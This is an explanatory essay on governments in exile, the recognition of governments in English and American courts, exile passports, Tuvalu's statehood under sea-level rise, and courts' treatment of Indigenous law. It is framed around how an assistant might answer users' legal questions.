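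The Germans confiscated bonds from Dutch owners and sold them on the black market. An American named Archimedes bought four from a Swiss firm, in breach of American wartime controls, and they ended up in a blocked account at the Federal Reserve Bank. Both Archimedes and the Dutch state claimed them. Judge Goddard rejected both claims in 1951. Two years later the appeal court also rejected the claim of Archimedes, who had wilfully ignored where the bonds came from, but it upheld the Dutch decree.

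Hall (1954), in *International Law-Power of Government-in-Exile to Enact Valid Legislation*, drew three conditions from the American cases. A court would enforce an exiled government's decree if:

- the property was in the United States when the lawsuit began
- it belonged to the exiled government or to someone living in the occupied country
- no American had a legitimate claim to it

Judges had to accept that an absent government could legislate at all before they could consider how far such a decree reached. Under an older view, an occupier completely replaced the enemy's government. Hall explains that this view lost support because the Hague rules on land warfare limit an occupier to the control it needs for public order and its own war effort, and leave sovereignty with the government it has driven out. This can leave gaps in the country's ordinary law that only the absent government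 has the authority to fill.

Courts in occupied countries later enforced some of this legislation at home. In 1945 Norway's Supreme Court upheld a decree issued during the occupation that restored the death penalty. A Belgian court had upheld a change to the time limits on lawsuits after the First World War. Hall adds that a decree meant to hamper the occupier in dealing with the territory is void, but cites Goddard's judgment, which the appeal court had just reversed on the Dutch claim.

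A Norwegian who asked in 1943 which law was in force in Oslo would have needed to know about both the occupation authorities' orders and the exiled government's decrees. The occupation authorities could immediately punish people who broke their orders. The exiled government's decrees had their main effect after the liberation, when Norwegian courts applied them to what people had done during the occupation. An assistant can describe a present-day exiled government's decree in much the same way, but it should add that many exiled governments never return.

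### Why English judges changed their minds

The Dutch decree had less effect in England. In *Bank voor Handel v Slatford*, a Dutch bank had deposited gold in London before the war. In July 1940 Britain transferred the gold to the Custodian of Enemy Property, who sold it for £2 million. The Dutch government returned its rights in the gold to the bank in 1950, and the bank sued the Custodian for the gold's current value. To win, the bank had to show that the decree had made the gold Dutch state property in May 1940, before the Custodian took it.

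Mr Justice Devlin ruled that the decree could transfer property in the Netherlands but not gold in London. He did not doubt that the Dutch ministers were a government, but he objected to Atkinson's use of public policy. Mok (2005) sets out Devlin's three reasons in *Foreign Act of State and Public Policy Exceptions*. First, Atkinson's approach would create a new head of public policy, which judges should not do lightly. Second, it would turn public policy from a ground for blocking harmful acts into a way of validating acts that otherwise had no effect. Third, it would make judges assess the political merits of each decree.

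The Court of Appeal agreed with Devlin in *Peer v Termidor* (2003), a dispute over the British copyright in Cuban songs. It held that *Lorentzen* was wrongly decided, and it refused to let a Cuban statute take the copyright from an American publishing group. Mok doubts that this settles the question, because Devlin wrote after the war and the Cuban case had none of the urgency of 1942. A future court might make an exception for an ally in similar danger. Until one does, an exiled government's decree has no more effect on property in England than any other foreign decree.

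The location of the property therefore matters as much to an assistant's answer as the standing of the government. If a user asks whether an exile government's decree has transferred a relative's bank account, the answer could depend on whether the account is in London or New York, even if Britain and the United States both recognise that government.

### Who may collect the state's money

An exiled government can use money that already belongs to the state without issuing a decree, but a court must accept that it is the government. This became harder to establish in Britain after 1980, when the Foreign Secretary, Lord Carrington, announced that the country would still recognise states but no longer governments, because people had kept mistaking recognition for approval.

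Until then, English judges had asked the Foreign Office which government it recognised. They now needed a new test, and Mr Justice Hobhouse, sitting in the Queen's Bench Division, set one out in 1992 in *Republic of Somalia v. Woodhouse Drake & Carey (Suisse) S.A.* Somalia had bought a cargo of rice in January 1991, just as rebels overthrew President Siad Barre. Fighting in Mogadishu kept the ship from unloading, the cargo was sold, and about $2.35 million was paid into court. An international conference in Djibouti then named an interim president, whose prime minister worked from a hotel in Riyadh. The interim government's solicitors asked for the money, saying Somalia urgently needed it to fight famine.

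Hobhouse listed four factors for deciding whether a body is a state's government:

1. whether it is the constitutional government
2. how much administrative control it has over the territory, of what kind, and how stable
3. whether the British government deals with it, and on what footing
4. in marginal cases, how widely other states recognise it as the government

The interim government failed on the first three criteria. The Djibouti agreement had not followed Somalia's constitution, the ministers controlled nothing, and the Foreign Office treated them as one faction among several. The government had some international support, but not enough to make up for these failures. Hobhouse concluded that Somalia had no government, and he left the money in court.

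Hobhouse wrote that a government that once held power lawfully may not lose its status as soon as it loses control, whereas a new regime has to establish control before it counts as a government. 7KBW's *Sierra Leone Telecommunications Co. Ltd. -v- Barclays Bank plc* (1998) summarises a case in which that distinction mattered. Soldiers had seized power in Sierra Leone and appointed a new board for the state telephone company, and the board tried to cancel the existing signatories' authority over the company's London bank account. The elected president was in exile in Guinea, but Britain still dealt with his government and the soldiers did not firmly control the country. The court held that the junta was not the government, so the old signatories kept their authority.

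Hobhouse did not weight his factors or set a time limit for a government that has lost control. Sierra Leone's president returned within weeks of the judgment. After ten years abroad his claim would have looked much weaker, but neither a judge nor an assistant could use the test to work out when it would have failed.

### Venezuela's gold

Hobhouse's test applies when the British government has not declared whom it recognises, but it had done so in the litigation over Venezuela's gold. Nicolás Maduro was running the country, but in January 2019 Juan Guaidó, the head of the National Assembly, claimed to be interim president, arguing that Maduro had usurped the office. Each man appointed a board for the central bank. The Bank of England, which held about $1.95 billion of Venezuelan gold, received conflicting instructions from the two boards and asked the court which to follow.

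In February 2019 the Foreign Secretary announced that Britain recognised Guaidó as interim president, as an exception to the 1980 policy. But Britain kept its ambassador in Caracas, Maduro's ambassador stayed in London, and Guaidó's representative did not get diplomatic status. In *"Maduro Board" of the Central Bank of Venezuela v "Guaidó Board"* (2021), the UK Supreme Court treated the Foreign Secretary's statement as conclusive under the "one voice" principle. The Court of Appeal had thought that Britain might still implicitly recognise Maduro as the person actually in charge, but the Supreme Court held that a clear statement left nothing to infer from Britain's dealings.

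Guaidó was never in exile during these events and made his appointments in Caracas, which helped his board. The UK Supreme Court explained that English courts will not normally question a foreign government's official acts within its own territory. If he had signed the appointments in Madrid, his opponents could have argued that this protection did not apply. Any government that does all its work abroad faces the same difficulty.

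The judges sent one question back to the Commercial Court, which was whether English courts should recognise the rulings by Venezuela's highest court that had declared Guaidó's appointments void. The Commercial Court could not give effect to any ruling that depended on Guaidó not being president. In July 2022 it found for Guaidó's board.

Venezuela's politics then changed faster than the litigation. Opposition legislators abolished Guaidó's interim presidency at the end of 2022. American forces captured Maduro in January 2026, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. *Venezuela Asks Britain for $1.95bn of Gold Buried Under London* (Lopez, 2026) reports that, after earthquakes in June, Rodríguez wrote to King Charles to ask for the gold. In August the government and the opposition agreed to seek it together, according to *Venezuela seeks return of 31 tonnes of gold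 worth €4bn* (Euronews, 2026).

A joint request should help, since the case began because the Bank had two sets of instructions. De La Cruz's *Venezuela demands to the Bank of England the return of gold reserves* (2026) reported for state radio that the Bank had not released the gold by late October, when Rodríguez told the foreign ministry and the attorney general to start proceedings. Perfil's *Venezuela exigió al Banco de Inglaterra la devolución inmediata de sus reservas* (2026) noted that the British ruling still favoured the opposition. Martinez's *Venezuela Gold Doubles in Value in London* (2026) estimated that the 31 tonnes were by then worth about $4 billion. On 28 November, Cedar News' *Venezuela's 31 tonnes of gold are worth over $4 billion* (2026) reported that the Bank still needed a court order to release any of it.

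An assistant that answers from memory could easily name Guaidó or Maduro here, so it should first search for the latest British statement and court order. It should also ask what the user needs, because no single answer to "Who is the government of Venezuela?" would have served everyone in 2021. A Venezuelan who wanted a birth certificate had to go to a registry under Maduro's control, while the Bank of England had to heed a court that accepted only Guaidó as president.

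### Can she travel on the exile passport?

The same approach works for the Belarusian with a passport from the opposition in exile. In September 2023, Alexander Lukashenko's government stopped its embassies from renewing passports. Belarusians abroad now have to renew them in Belarus, where many would risk arrest. Partly in response, the opposition cabinet around Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya designed its own passport.

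She can travel on it only if the officials who inspect it accept it. No country was known to accept it for crossing borders when the opposition introduced it. The assistant should check whether that has changed for her destination and for any country where she changes planes. The airline could also refuse to board her, since carriers can be fined for bringing in passengers without valid documents, and their staff rely on a database of accepted documents. Unless she finds a country that accepts it, she should assume she can't travel on it.

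This answer would be the same even if every government in Europe regarded Tsikhanouskaya as the rightful winner of the 2020 election. A government can support an exiled movement, host its offices and meet its leaders without accepting its passports. Conversely, after the Soviet Union annexed the Baltic states, the United States let their diplomats stay on and accepted passports from Baltic consulates for decades, although no free Baltic government existed to instruct those consulates.

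The assistant should then tell her what might work instead. Poland and Lithuania issue travel documents to some foreigners who cannot get a passport from their own country, and a recognised refugee can usually get a refugee travel document from the country that granted protection. Her old Belarusian passport may still be valid, and if it has expired, an office may still accept it as proof of identity.

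If the form that requires a passport number is a visa application or an airline booking, she needs to enter a travel document that the recipient accepts. Entering the exile passport's number could lead to a refusal or look like a false statement. If the form only requires identification, the office may take her residence card. The assistant can help her find the right field, or draft a short note to the office explaining which documents she holds and who issued each. It has no reason to refuse this help, and it doesn't need to decide who won the election to give it.

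### Tibetan, Burmese and Afghan papers

Acceptance of bodies that lack full control of their country varies widely. The Central Tibetan Administration, based in Dharamsala in India, has an elected leader and a parliament, but no state recognises it as Tibet's government. It issues a "Green Book" to Tibetans who pay it voluntary contributions. The book is used within the community, for instance for voting in exile elections, but Tibetans in India generally need an identity certificate from the Indian government to travel. The administration's justice commission can settle civil disputes between people who agree to this, much as an arbitrator would. Its rules therefore bind some people in practice, because those people consent and Indian law allows it.

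Unlike governments wholly in exile, Myanmar's National Unity Government is partly inside the country. Elected politicians formed it after the 2021 military coup, and armed groups allied with it hold some territory. International bodies have been inconsistent about which side represents Myanmar. The UN's credentials committee repeatedly put off a decision, so the ambassador from before the coup, who sided with the National Unity Government, kept Myanmar's seat. But at the International Court of Justice in 2022, the military's representatives appeared for Myanmar. An assistant asked who represents Myanmar therefore needs to know which international body the user means.

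A user with an Afghan document may need two authorities to accept it. Many Afghan embassies stayed loyal to the republic that fell in August 2021. In July 2024 the Taliban announced that they would no longer honour passports and other papers from 14 of those missions, including the ones in London, Berlin and Canberra. An Afghan in Germany might have a certificate from the Berlin embassy that a German office accepts and an office in Kabul rejects. The rejection may not matter if she needs the certificate for a German residence permit, but it probably will if she needs it to sell her late father's house in Herat.

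### A state that expects to lose its land

Tuvalu has about 10,000 people on nine low islands in the Pacific. Nobody disputes that it is a state or who governs it. Rising seas could flood homes and spoil fresh water, making the islands uninhabitable long before they disappear. On a literal reading, Tuvalu could eventually fail two of the four Montevideo criteria for statehood, a defined territory and a permanent population.

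Tuvalu's constitution, in force since October 2023, declares that the state will remain in perpetuity even if it loses its physical territory to climate change. This binds Tuvalu's own institutions, but it can't oblige other countries, such as France or Japan, to keep treating Tuvalu as a state.

Under the Falepili Union, a treaty in force since August 2024, Australia and Tuvalu agree that Tuvalu's statehood and sovereignty will continue despite sea-level rise. Australia also offers up to 280 Tuvaluans a year a permanent visa to live, work and study there. At that rate, it would take about 36 years to move 10,000 people, ignoring births and deaths. Applications in the first ballot, in 2025, covered more than 8,000 people, including family members.

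The treaty limits Tuvalu's independence by requiring Australia's agreement before Tuvalu makes security or defence arrangements with any other state. Critics regard this as an Australian veto over part of Tuvalu's foreign policy. Capacity to enter into relations with other states is one of the Montevideo criteria for statehood, so a sceptic could say that the treaty weakens one sign of statehood while protecting the others. However, states have often accepted such limits by treaty without ceasing to be states, and Tuvalu can withdraw from this one.

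The International Court of Justice commented briefly on statehood in its climate opinion of July 2025, saying that once a state exists, the disappearance of one of its constituent elements would not necessarily end its statehood. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but governments and courts give them great weight. "Not necessarily" leaves open that a state might end, and the court referred to the loss of only one element. A state that lost its land, and whose people then scattered and stopped electing a government, would have lost more than one.

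A working group of the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, studied sea-level rise from 2019 to 2025 and found broad support among governments for the continuity of statehood. Pacific leaders had declared in 2023 that their statehood would continue regardless of sea-level rise. Some lawyers describe the result as a presumption that an existing state continues unless something clearly ends it.

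Practice supports a presumption of that kind, and Somalia is the best example from the cases above. Hobhouse found in 1992 that it had no government, yet nobody in court doubted that the Republic of Somalia existed and owned the $2.35 million. It had lost one of the four criteria completely and was still a state. But Somalia's land and people remained, and everyone expected a government to form sooner or later. Governments in exile also relied on the prospect of going home. Tuvaluans might have no such prospect, so these precedents are stronger evidence that a state can survive a long interruption than that it can survive a permanent loss.

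### The Order of Malta

The Sovereign Order of Malta, a Catholic order that does medical and relief work, ruled Malta until Napoleon expelled it in 1798. It has governed no territory since then but has kept a form of sovereignty. Its headquarters are in Rome. It has diplomatic relations with more than 110 states and observer status at the United Nations, and it issues a small number of passports, mainly to its officials and diplomats.

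Italy's attitude matters most because the Order of Malta is based there. The Order's *Relations with Italy* cites an 1884 convention on wartime health care and a 1927 royal decree as signs that the monarchy accepted the Order's diplomatic standing. That is the Order's own account, but Italian judges have taken a similar view. The headnote of *Nanni and Others v. Pace and The Sovereign Order of Malta* (1945), on a 1935 judgment, classes the Order among subjects of international law other than states, under the words "Sovereignty without Territory".

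*A Blueprint for Survival* (Rouleau Dick, 2020) presents the Order as a possible precedent for low-lying island states. The article points out that most other proposals depend on new legal instruments, new readings of existing rules, or the goodwill of other states. The Order already exists, so a lawyer for Tuvalu can cite it against the claim that sovereignty without land is a contradiction.

The Order is a poor model for daily life in a state, however. Its members remain citizens of their own countries and don't look to it for rules on marriage, tax or theft. Its constitution and internal courts govern its own organisation, but its ambulance drivers in Rome obey Italian traffic law. It also still depends on Italy's cooperation and other governments' willingness to deal with it. If Tuvalu ended up with only what the Order has, it would keep its diplomats and its seat at international meetings,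 but Australian or New Zealand law would govern nearly everything its citizens did.

### What Tuvaluan law could still govern

Much of the law on lost territory concerns whether the state survives. Individual Tuvaluans will more often need to know what their state's survival does for them, and the answers to that are much less certain.

| Matter | Reasonably settled | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Statehood | Broad support for a presumption that the state continues | Whether losing people and government as well would end it |
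| Waters and fishing | States need not redraw established sea boundaries as coasts recede | How a government abroad would police them |
| Citizenship | Loss of land does not by itself cancel anyone's nationality | Whether later generations keep it, and who accepts their passports |
| Courts | Tuvalu's courts can sit in Tuvalu | Where they could sit afterwards, and who would enforce their orders |
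| Life abroad | The host country's law applies to people living there | How much room the host would leave for Tuvaluan law |

Tuvalu earns much of its income from fishing licences. In its 2025 opinion, the International Court of Justice accepted that states need not update their established maritime boundaries when the coast moves. A Tuvaluan government in Brisbane or Suva could therefore still earn income from licences, and its licensing law would apply to a defined area of sea. Foreign captains would have a practical reason to obey that law, at least if someone patrolled the area.

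Courts are harder, because a state needs another state's permission to run a court in that state's territory, but some have given it. A 1941 British law let Allied governments set up maritime courts in Britain. In 2000, Scottish judges sitting at a former air base in the Netherlands tried two Libyans for the Lockerbie bombing under Scots law, with Dutch consent. Australia could likewise let Tuvaluan judges sit there to hear, for example, disputes over Tuvaluan citizenship or family land. The Falepili treaty doesn't provide for this. Even if a later treaty did, a Tuvaluan court would probably need Australian help to take money from someone's Australian bank account.

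Tuvaluan statutes would also refer to places and institutions that no longer worked as before. A milder version of this problem arose in the Court of Appeal's *Mahmoud v Breish and Hussein* (2020), where rival officials disputed who properly headed Libya's state investment fund. The statute governing the fund gave seats on its board of trustees to members of the General People's Committee, which had ceased to exist. Both sides accepted that the statute still applied and, broadly, that its references could cover the equivalent officers of a later government. A judge might read a Tuvaluan law on island councils in a similar way if those councils had moved abroad, but finding an equivalent for a plot of land under water would be much harder.

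As more Tuvaluans leave for good, ordinary conflict-of-laws rules would lead foreign courts to apply Tuvaluan law less often in private matters such as inheritance, without anyone deciding that Tuvalu has ceased to exist. A Tuvaluan who settles permanently in Brisbane acquires a domicile there, so Queensland law would normally decide who inherits her savings, even if Tuvalu were thriving.

### Whose citizen will the child be?

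The Tuvaluan parent in Australia is asking about one child, and much of the uncertainty above doesn't affect the answer. The assistant should begin with the law in force when the child was born, which means asking about the parents' immigration status.

A child born in Australia is an Australian citizen from birth if at least one parent is a citizen or permanent resident at the time. The Falepili visa gives permanent residence, so a child born there to someone who came on that visa will be Australian. Tuvalu also gives citizenship by descent to a child born abroad if either parent is a citizen, and both countries allow dual citizenship, so this child would probably be a citizen of both. If flooding later made the islands uninhabitable, the child would still be Australian and would not lose Tuvaluan citizenship for that reason alone.

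But if both parents have temporary visas, as many seasonal farm workers do, the child would normally be Tuvaluan only. Australian law makes a child born there a citizen on their tenth birthday if they have lived mainly in Australia since birth, but a family that has to leave before then cannot count on this. If Tuvalu stopped functioning as a state, the child could be left with a nationality that no office could confirm. Australia's route to citizenship for stateless people born in the country might not help, because it is meant for those who have never had another nationality.

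The parent can reduce that risk now by registering the birth with both countries and keeping certified copies of the child's birth certificate and the parent's proof of Tuvaluan citizenship. The assistant should also suggest checking the current rules with Australia's Home Affairs department and Tuvalu's authorities, since either country may change its law as more people move.

If the parent asks about grandchildren, the assistant should be more tentative. The grandchildren's Tuvaluan citizenship will depend on what Tuvalu's parliament decides over the next few decades, whether someone still keeps the register, and whether border officials elsewhere still accept the passport.

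## When does Indigenous law govern, and who can say what it is?

Tuvaluans who move to Australia may one day keep some of their own law while living mostly under another country's. Many Indigenous peoples have lived that way for generations. The Navajo Nation, for example, has its own legislature, courts and police inside the United States.

The surrounding state's courts usually decide how much effect Indigenous law has outside an Indigenous people's own institutions. Some courts treat it as law in its own right. Some give it limited effect, for instance by considering a people's customs when developing the state's own law. Others deny that it has any legal force, though the people continue to assert it.

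A state can recognise Indigenous law on one subject and not on another. In 1992 Australia's High Court accepted that Aboriginal rights to land had survived colonisation. Two years later its chief justice rejected an argument that Aboriginal criminal law had survived too. An assistant therefore can't say much about whether a country recognises Indigenous law until it knows what the user wants to do.

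### Courts that treat it as law

In 1867 a Montreal judge upheld a Cree marriage in a case that resembles the one about the couple from Hargeisa. William Connolly, a fur trader, had married Suzanne, a Cree woman, under Cree customary law in what is now northern Alberta. After 28 years with her, he married Julia Woolrich in a Christian ceremony. When Connolly died, a son from the first marriage claimed part of his estate, and Woolrich replied that the Cree marriage had never been valid. According to a summary published with the Quebec Superior Court's *Excerpts from Connolly v. Woolrich et al*, the judge, Mr Justice Monk, reasoned that courts should not set Indigenous traditions aside without good reason.

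The appeal judges agreed on the result in 1869. But the headnote of *Johnstone et al. v. Connolly*, decided by the Quebec Queen's Bench, mentions that the region had no ministers, priests or magistrates at the time. If the decision depended on that, a couple who married under Cree law after a missionary had arrived might have lost, even though Monk's reasoning would have protected them.

Later judges were less generous. In 1884 one wrote disparagingly about relations between men and women in "savage life" (quoted in *A Striking Contrast*). *The Judicial Recognition of Indigenous Legal Traditions* (Walters, 2021) describes how lawyers forgot *Connolly* for more than a century and now often celebrate it as a model for a Canada with several legal traditions.

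American courts have gone further by leaving whole categories of cases to tribal courts. (American law uses "Indian" as a legal term, mainly for members of recognised tribes.) In *Williams v Lee* (1959), a non-Indian who ran a store on the Navajo reservation sued a Navajo couple in an Arizona court over goods bought on credit. The US Supreme Court held that the claim belonged in the Navajo courts, because letting Arizona hear it would have infringed the right of reservation Indians "to make their own laws and be ruled by them".

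In *McGirt v Oklahoma* (2020), jurisdiction depended on whether the crimes took place on a reservation. Oklahoma had convicted Jimcy McGirt, a member of the Seminole Nation, of crimes committed on land that Congress had promised to the Creek Nation in the nineteenth century. State officials had long treated the area as under state jurisdiction. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Congress had never abolished the reservation, so only the federal government could try McGirt for those crimes.

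Two years later, in *Oklahoma v Castro-Huerta*, the court let states prosecute non-Indians for crimes against Indians on reservations, alongside the federal government. The defendant had neglected his Cherokee stepdaughter in Tulsa. *McGirt* still protects Indian defendants from state prosecution, so two people who commit the same crime on the same street may face different prosecutors. To say which criminal law applies there, an assistant has to know who is Indian in the legal sense as well as where the user is.

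Tribal membership also matters in civil cases. In 1997 the Supreme Court held that a tribal court could not hear a claim between two nonmembers over a car crash on a state highway through a North Dakota reservation. In *Reflections on Professionalism in Tribal Jurisdictions*, Fletcher calls that decision devastating for tribes that want to regulate what nonmembers do on their land.

Bolivia's 2009 constitution gives Indigenous jurisdiction equal rank with the ordinary courts and requires public authorities to obey its decisions. But a statute passed the next year removed murder, rape, drug trafficking, employment disputes and many other matters from that jurisdiction. A community can still decide how to divide land it owns collectively, but a member who wants to sue a mining company for unpaid wages has to use the state's courts.

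### Courts that give it limited effect

New Zealand's leading case began when a jury convicted Peter Ellis, a Christchurch creche worker, on 16 counts of sexually abusing children. The conviction had nothing to do with Māori law. Ellis spent seven years in jail and maintained his innocence until he died of cancer, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Tikanga recognised as relevant in Aotearoa law in landmark Peter Ellis ruling* (2022). His last appeal was still pending, so the Supreme Court had to decide whether it could continue after his death.

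The judges considered tikanga, the body of Māori law, custom and values. One relevant concept was mana, roughly a person's standing or authority. If mana outlasts a person's life, a wrongful conviction still matters after the person dies. The court let the appeal continue, and in October 2022 it quashed the convictions.

All five judges agreed that tikanga, where relevant, will continue to influence the common law (the law that judges develop through their decisions). Russell McVeagh's *Supreme Court considers place of tikanga in the law*, a law firm's commentary, describes this as confirming the existing position. According to Snelgar (2024), the majority also dropped the tests that colonial courts had set for admitting custom and called tikanga the first law of New Zealand. The Otago Daily Times' *Ellis case shows duality of NZ law* reported that the other two judges, Mark O'Regan and Terence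 Arnold, thought the case unsuitable for such general pronouncements.

Snelgar sorts tikanga claims into three kinds: claims to customary property rights, requests that a court weigh tikanga values alongside other considerations, and requests that a court find what the tikanga is in a particular situation. *Takamore v Clarke* (2012), in which a man's partner and his Māori relatives disagreed about where to bury him, was of the second kind. The Supreme Court held that the executor makes that decision but must take tikanga into account. If a user wanted to bury her brother on ancestral land against the executor's wishes, an assistant would mislead her by saying either that tikanga decides the matter or that it has no legal effect.

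The lawyer Peter Watts has attacked *Ellis*. As LawFuel's *Tikanga, Ellis, and a Legal Earthquake* reports, he points out that neither Ellis nor the complainants were Māori and that neither side had raised tikanga before the court did. He worries that tikanga may now affect almost any legal question. Chapman Tripp's *Weaving tikanga Māori and the common law into new cloth* identifies the more practical problem that lower courts have little guidance on what to do when the parties disagree about what tikanga requires. RNZ's *Can the courts measure mana?* describes two later cases in which judges struggled with the concept.

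Canada gave Indigenous law a stronger but narrower effect through a 2019 statute on child and family services. Under the Act, Indigenous peoples can make their own laws on the subject, which have the force of federal law and prevail over conflicting provincial laws. Quebec challenged the Act, and its Court of Appeal struck down the two provisions that gave Indigenous laws this priority. But the court also found, as JFK Law's *SCC upholds Indigenous jurisdiction* explains, that Indigenous peoples have an inherent constitutional right to govern themselves in this field.

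In February 2024 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the whole Act. According to the Court's *Case in Brief* (2024), the judges treated the priority provisions as ordinary federal lawmaking. Parliament had "incorporated by reference" whatever laws Indigenous peoples make on child welfare, just as one contract can adopt the terms of another. The judges did not need to decide whether the inherent right exists.

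A social worker in Quebec would get the same answer under either court's theory, because an Indigenous child-welfare law that meets the Act's conditions prevails over a conflicting provincial one. The theories would differ in practice if Parliament repealed the Act. Indigenous laws would then lose their federal force under the Supreme Court's reasoning, but Indigenous peoples could still rely on the constitution under the Quebec court's.

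### Law that the state denies

Wet'suwet'en hereditary chiefs in British Columbia opposed a gas pipeline across their territory, although several elected band councils had signed agreements with the company. Supporters of the chiefs blocked a road and argued that they were following Wet'suwet'en law. In 2019 a judge granted the company an injunction, holding that Indigenous customary law generally has no effect in Canadian law until a treaty, a statute or a court declaration recognises it.

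Someone who asked an assistant whether they could join that blockade would need to know that the chiefs claimed authority over the land under Wet'suwet'en law and that police could arrest people for defying the injunction. The chiefs' claim rested on the long-standing institutions of a real people, unlike the pseudolaw of people who invent an Indigenous identity to escape a fine.

Land claims that were once denied can later be recognized. Aboriginal title is a right to land based on a people's occupation of it before the Crown claimed sovereignty. Brown (2026), in *Bill C-39, DRIPA, Gitxaała and the unfinished land question in BC*, traces the modern history of this title to *Calder* (1973), in which most of the Supreme Court of Canada's judges accepted that it did not depend on formal recognition by the Crown but disagreed about whether the Nisga'a people still held title.

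In August 2025 a British Columbia judge declared that the Cowichan hold Aboriginal title to land in Richmond, near Vancouver, and that some titles held there by the city and the federal government were invalid. In December 2025 New Brunswick's Court of Appeal held that the Wolastoqey could not obtain a declaration of title over land that private companies own. The rulings came from different provinces, and higher courts can still change the law on both issues, so an assistant should check for appeals before it tells a homeowner or a First Nation what their rights are.

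### The UN Declaration

Article 34 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, affirms a right to maintain distinctive customs and institutions, including "juridical systems or customs, in accordance with international human rights standards". The Declaration is not a treaty and does not by itself oblige a national court to apply Indigenous law. Article 34 also leaves open who decides whether a people's law meets human rights standards.

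A 2019 British Columbia act, known as DRIPA, commits the province to bringing its laws into line with the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. The Gitxaala Nation and the Ehattesaht First Nation relied on it to challenge an online system that let people register mineral claims on the nations' territories without prior consultation with the nations. A trial judge ruled in 2023 that the province had a constitutional duty to consult, but that the act had not made the Declaration part of provincial law.

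In December 2025 the Court of Appeal reversed the second part of that ruling, two to one. OKT Law (2025) reports the majority's view that the Declaration has "immediate legal effect" and that courts must interpret statutes consistently with it. Young Anderson's *British Columbia Court of Appeal finds UNDRIP Applicable to Law in BC* (2025) adds that the Declaration operates as an interpretive aid. Bankes (2025) chose the subtitle "The Sky Has Not Fallen In" for his commentary, *Gitxaala and the Conundrum of UNDRIP Implementing Legislation*.

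The ruling concerned the province's mining law and did not make Gitxaala law binding on miners. Article 34 might help a lawyer argue that a judge should read an unclear statute in a way that leaves room for a people's own courts.

Even that may not last, because the province's new Conservative government plans to repeal DRIPA in the spring of 2027 and has asked the Supreme Court of Canada to postpone the province's appeal until then (Fraser Valley News Network, *BC Attorney General Asks Supreme Court of Canada to Hold Off*, 2026). Waters (2026) reported in October, in *B.C.'s Indigenous Rights law is now an election issue*, that both main parties had campaigned against the act. The attorney general, Caroline Elliott, said that repeal would not change the province's constitutional obligations. An assistant should therefore include a date in any answer about the Declaration's effect in British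 Columbia, and shouldn't infer that Aboriginal title or the duty to consult would end if the act were repealed.

### Which court will decide the custody case?

The grandmother in the custody dispute asks whether the tribe's court or the state's court will decide. In the United States, that depends mainly on the Indian Child Welfare Act (ICWA) of 1978. Congress passed it after hearing evidence that welfare agencies and courts were removing very large numbers of Native children from their families. In one set of figures the U.S. Supreme Court later cited, Indian children were adopted at eight times the rate of other children, and about 90% of the placements were in non-Indian homes.

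The assistant should first find out whether the child is an "Indian child" under the act. That means the child is under 18, unmarried, and either a member of a federally recognised tribe or both eligible for membership and the biological child of a member. Ancestry alone isn't enough. The tribe decides who its members are, so neither a DNA test nor the assistant can settle the question, and the grandmother should ask the tribe's enrolment office.

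ICWA also applies only to certain types of case. It covers foster care, guardianship, the termination of parental rights and adoption, but not a divorce in which one parent gets custody. A dispute between a grandmother and an unrelated couple will probably fall within the act, but she should tell the assistant what kind of order the court papers are for.

| The child's situation | Which court decides | What a parent's objection does |
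|---|---|---|
| Not an "Indian child" under ICWA | Usually the state court | ICWA gives it no effect |
| Lives or is domiciled on the reservation | Usually the tribal court alone | Does not move the case to the state court |
| Already a ward of the tribal court | The tribal court, wherever the child lives | Does not move the case to the state court |
| Lives and is domiciled elsewhere; foster care or termination of parental rights | The state court, unless it transfers the case | Either parent can block the transfer |
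| Lives and is domiciled elsewhere; adoption | The state court; ICWA does not require a transfer | State courts may consider a parent's preference about placement |

The second row includes "usually" because Congress has given some states a share of jurisdiction on certain reservations, so the assistant should check the rules for the specific state and tribe. In the fourth row, a parent, the tribe or an "Indian custodian" can ask for a transfer to tribal court. The state court must grant it unless a parent objects, the tribal court declines the case, or there is good cause to keep the case in state court.

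The outcome of *Mississippi Band of Choctaw Indians v. Holyfield* (1989) depended on domicile. According to Groth's paper of the same name, the unmarried parents of twins were both enrolled members of the tribe and lived on the Choctaw reservation. They travelled more than 200 miles to have the babies elsewhere and signed forms consenting to their adoption by a couple named Holyfield. A Mississippi court approved the adoption, and the tribe asked it to cancel the order.

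The Mississippi courts found that the twins had never been on the reservation and so couldn't be domiciled there. The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that Congress wanted "domicile" to have one federal meaning, and that under the usual rule children take their parents' domicile, or their mother's if the parents are unmarried. The twins' mother was domiciled on the reservation, so the twins were too, and only the tribal court could decide on their adoption, even though both parents had agreed to it (Murray 1990, *Indian Child Welfare Act*).

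The parents' wishes can therefore decide one case and have no effect on a similar one. In *Holyfield*, both parents wanted a state court to approve the adoption, and it made no difference. If they had moved permanently to Jackson and the state had later tried to end their parental rights, either of them could have kept the case out of tribal court by objecting. The Supreme Court reasoned that the tribe has its own interest in its children, which parents could otherwise defeat by making a short trip.

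A tribal court doesn't necessarily favour Native relatives. After the Supreme Court's decision, the Choctaw court let Vivian Holyfield keep the twins, who had by then lived with her for several years. Winning on jurisdiction therefore wouldn't guarantee the grandmother custody.

She also asks whether the judge will apply the tribe's own law. A tribal judge will, using the tribe's children's code if it has one, its earlier decisions, and sometimes its customs. A state judge will apply state law and ICWA's federal standards, but tribal law still matters in several ways. Under the act, a tribe's law or custom determines who counts as extended family and can make someone an Indian custodian. In adoptions, ICWA gives preference first to the child's extended family, then to other members of the tribe, and then to other Indian families. The tribe can change that order by resolution.

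This may help the grandmother. If the parents left the child in her care and she is herself Indian, she may already be an Indian custodian, with a right to join the state case and request a transfer. If the couple are trying to adopt the child, she should formally apply to adopt too, because the Supreme Court held in 2013 that the preferences don't help relatives who have not done so. The assistant can explain this, but it should urge her to contact the tribe's child-welfare office at once, because she may have only days to respond to court papers and the tribe can intervene at any point in a state case over ending parental rights.

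### How a judge finds out what the custom is

Much of the law the grandmother needs is in writing. *Portrait of Tribal Courts* reports between 250 and 300 tribal trial courts and more than 150 appellate courts, and notes that no two tribal judiciaries are identical. The National Indian Law Library's *2025 Tribal Courts Cases* (2025) lists recent decisions by month, including employment disputes at an Oneida casino. Access was much worse when Newton wrote *Tribal Court Praxis* (1998), as scholars could not obtain many tribal codes and constitutions.

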